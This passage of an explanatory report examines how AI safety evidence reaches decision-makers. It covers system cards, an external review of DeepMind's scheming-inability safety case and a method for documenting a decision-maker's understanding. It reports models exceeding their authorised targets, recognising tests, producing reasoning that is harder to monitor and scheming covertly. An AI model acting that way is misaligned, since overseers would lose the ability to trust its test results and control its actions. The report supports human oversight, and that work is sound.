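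A system card can also rely on a judgement made in an earlier one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, cites the company's earlier assessment that Claude Fable 5, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, posed "very low" alignment risk. It adds that Opus 5 showed no new concerning properties. In a later card, for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to "low". It cited greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests, so the change came from how models had behaved rather than from a finding about their internals.

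OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra its "most aligned model" on the launch page and tells users they can delegate tasks to it with greater confidence. It supports this with a test that gave models very hard or impossible tasks. An earlier model went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases, and Astra in none.

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 3 September 2026. Six days later, the company expanded the card's limitations, adding that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It advised readers to consider the results alongside remaining failures, signs that the model recognised tests, and limits on monitoring. Anyone who read the card before the change would have missed the fuller warning unless they returned to it.

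These limits matter for the 0% figure. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research, a safety lab, found signs in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort that Astra recognised it was being tested. Forkast also reports that Astra's written reasoning had become harder to monitor than its predecessor's. A count of failures is limited too, because a model that failed 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing, for instance, all 100 trials of a test.

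### An outside review of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. In 2025, Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The company reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and tests suggested that Gemini lacked at least one of these.

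Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues assessed this argument from outside the company in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026). They judged that the tests gave "moderate confirmation" that the model did not show such stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only "weak confirmation" that it lacked the stealth to do harm in real use, which was the claim that mattered to a decision. They reached the same two verdicts about the model's awareness of its situation. DeepMind was using behavioural tests to support a claim that dangerous abilities were absent inside the model.

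The reviewers also doubted that severe harm requires much stealth. They cited a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed 8.5 million computers in July 2024 and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more, although nobody was hiding anything. Their other main example, a trading error that cost the firm Knight Capital over $460 million, is below their own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm.

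DeepMind listed several objections to its own argument and called them important, but still concluded that the case would hold in the near future. The reviewers point out that DeepMind did not estimate the remaining risk or explain why it was acceptable. A reader therefore could not work out from the objections how much less confident to be in the case. The reviewers could not tell whether the case had informed the decision to release Gemini 2.5 Pro or was only exploratory research.

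The reviewers' verdicts are judgements rather than measurements, and they set out to show that the system was unsafe, to offset the developer's bias towards finding it safe. They also held the case to the standard for a release decision, which may be unfair if DeepMind never used it for one.

### Documenting what the decision-maker understands

Some of the same people later proposed a way to check whether a safety case has been understood by the person relying on it. In August 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, argued that a good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system. Time pressure and AI-written documents now make that a less safe assumption. Their method has six main steps:

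1. The organisation names the decision, the person accountable for it and the consequences of getting it wrong.
2. Specialists set out the safety argument and explain why it is sufficient for this decision. They check that it is consistent, rests on evidence and fits what outsiders know, and that its simplifications are "true enough" in Elgin's sense.
3. The decision-maker writes a statement claiming to understand four things well enough: the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision, and why this is the right decision to be considering.
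4. For each of the four, the decision-maker shows that they can explain it in their own words, reason from the evidence to the conclusion, predict what would change if the evidence or the use of the system changed, challenge the argument, and revise it. Where they depend on someone else's understanding, they give reasons for trusting that person.
5. The decision-maker keeps a register of what they do not understand and notes whether the decision depends on each item.
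6. They judge their understanding sufficient, sufficient with reservations, or insufficient. Serious gaps send the argument back to the specialists or stop the decision.

The register prevents a long list of caveats from hiding the one that matters. Take the invented regulator who received a full report on a model's "deception feature". Two entries might look like this:

| What the regulator does not fully understand | Does the decision depend on it? | What happens next |
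|---|---|---|
| How the team trained the SAE | No, the regulator only needs to know how well the inspection works | Record the gap and continue |
| Whether the feature responds to lies that nobody told the model to tell | Yes | Ask for a test, give reasons for relying on an expert, or withhold approval |

The regulator could show that they can predict the inspection's results by estimating how many of 100 deceptive models it would pass. The inspection caught 12 of 40 deceptive models, so the answer is about 70. A regulator who answered "hardly any" would have seen the catch rate but not understood it.

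Barrett and colleagues tried the method on an imaginary robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent. A team of four, with two people in support, worked on it for 12 weeks. They could not justify deploying the agent as originally planned, so they changed the decision to whether the company should invest in more safeguards and evidence. Preparing the personal statements made team members admit gaps in their understanding, even though they had worked on the safety argument themselves.

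Tests of all five abilities exist for each of the four subjects, but nobody has taken them yet, so it is unknown whether they measure understanding or whether people who pass them make better decisions. Until someone marks such a test, the statement is largely a person's account of their own understanding, and the experiments on zippers and loan models give good reason to doubt such accounts.

The method may also be hard to use in a large organisation. A chief executive might rely on a technical director, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the engineers. Barrett and colleagues leave open how the executive could show that this trust is justified. The manager of mortgage investments who relied on the rating agencies' analysis could probably have easily given reasons for trusting them.

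### Choosing between the options

Caveats have the most direct experimental support, but it is modest. A general reminder helped on one of two tasks. The scores in He and colleagues' study helped more because each applied to a particular answer. The equivalent for an interpretability result would be its catch rate, stated in the same sentence as the finding, both on the launch page and in the system card.

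Two-sided summaries are promising but barely tested, and the benefit Palod and colleagues found could easily be due to chance. An overseer could still ask for the strongest argument against approval, preferably from someone who does not work for the developer.

The evidence for prediction tests comes mainly from the study of loan models, where people who took the test became less confident only when they saw their scores. Overseers should therefore see their scores before deciding. The study did not show that people then made better decisions, but a few questions like the one about 100 deceptive models would take minutes and could expose a misunderstanding that a caveat had failed to prevent.

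A serious weakness of prediction tests is that an overseer can understand a report perfectly even when the report is wrong. Only independent review addresses this. Outside researchers corrected several interpretability claims that had passed their original tests, and reviewers of DeepMind's Gemini case found unresolved objections. Nobody has compared decisions made with and without such a review, so its effect on what overseers approve is unknown. Such reviews are also slow. The Gemini review took about four person-months and appeared ten months after the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, too late to affect the model's release.
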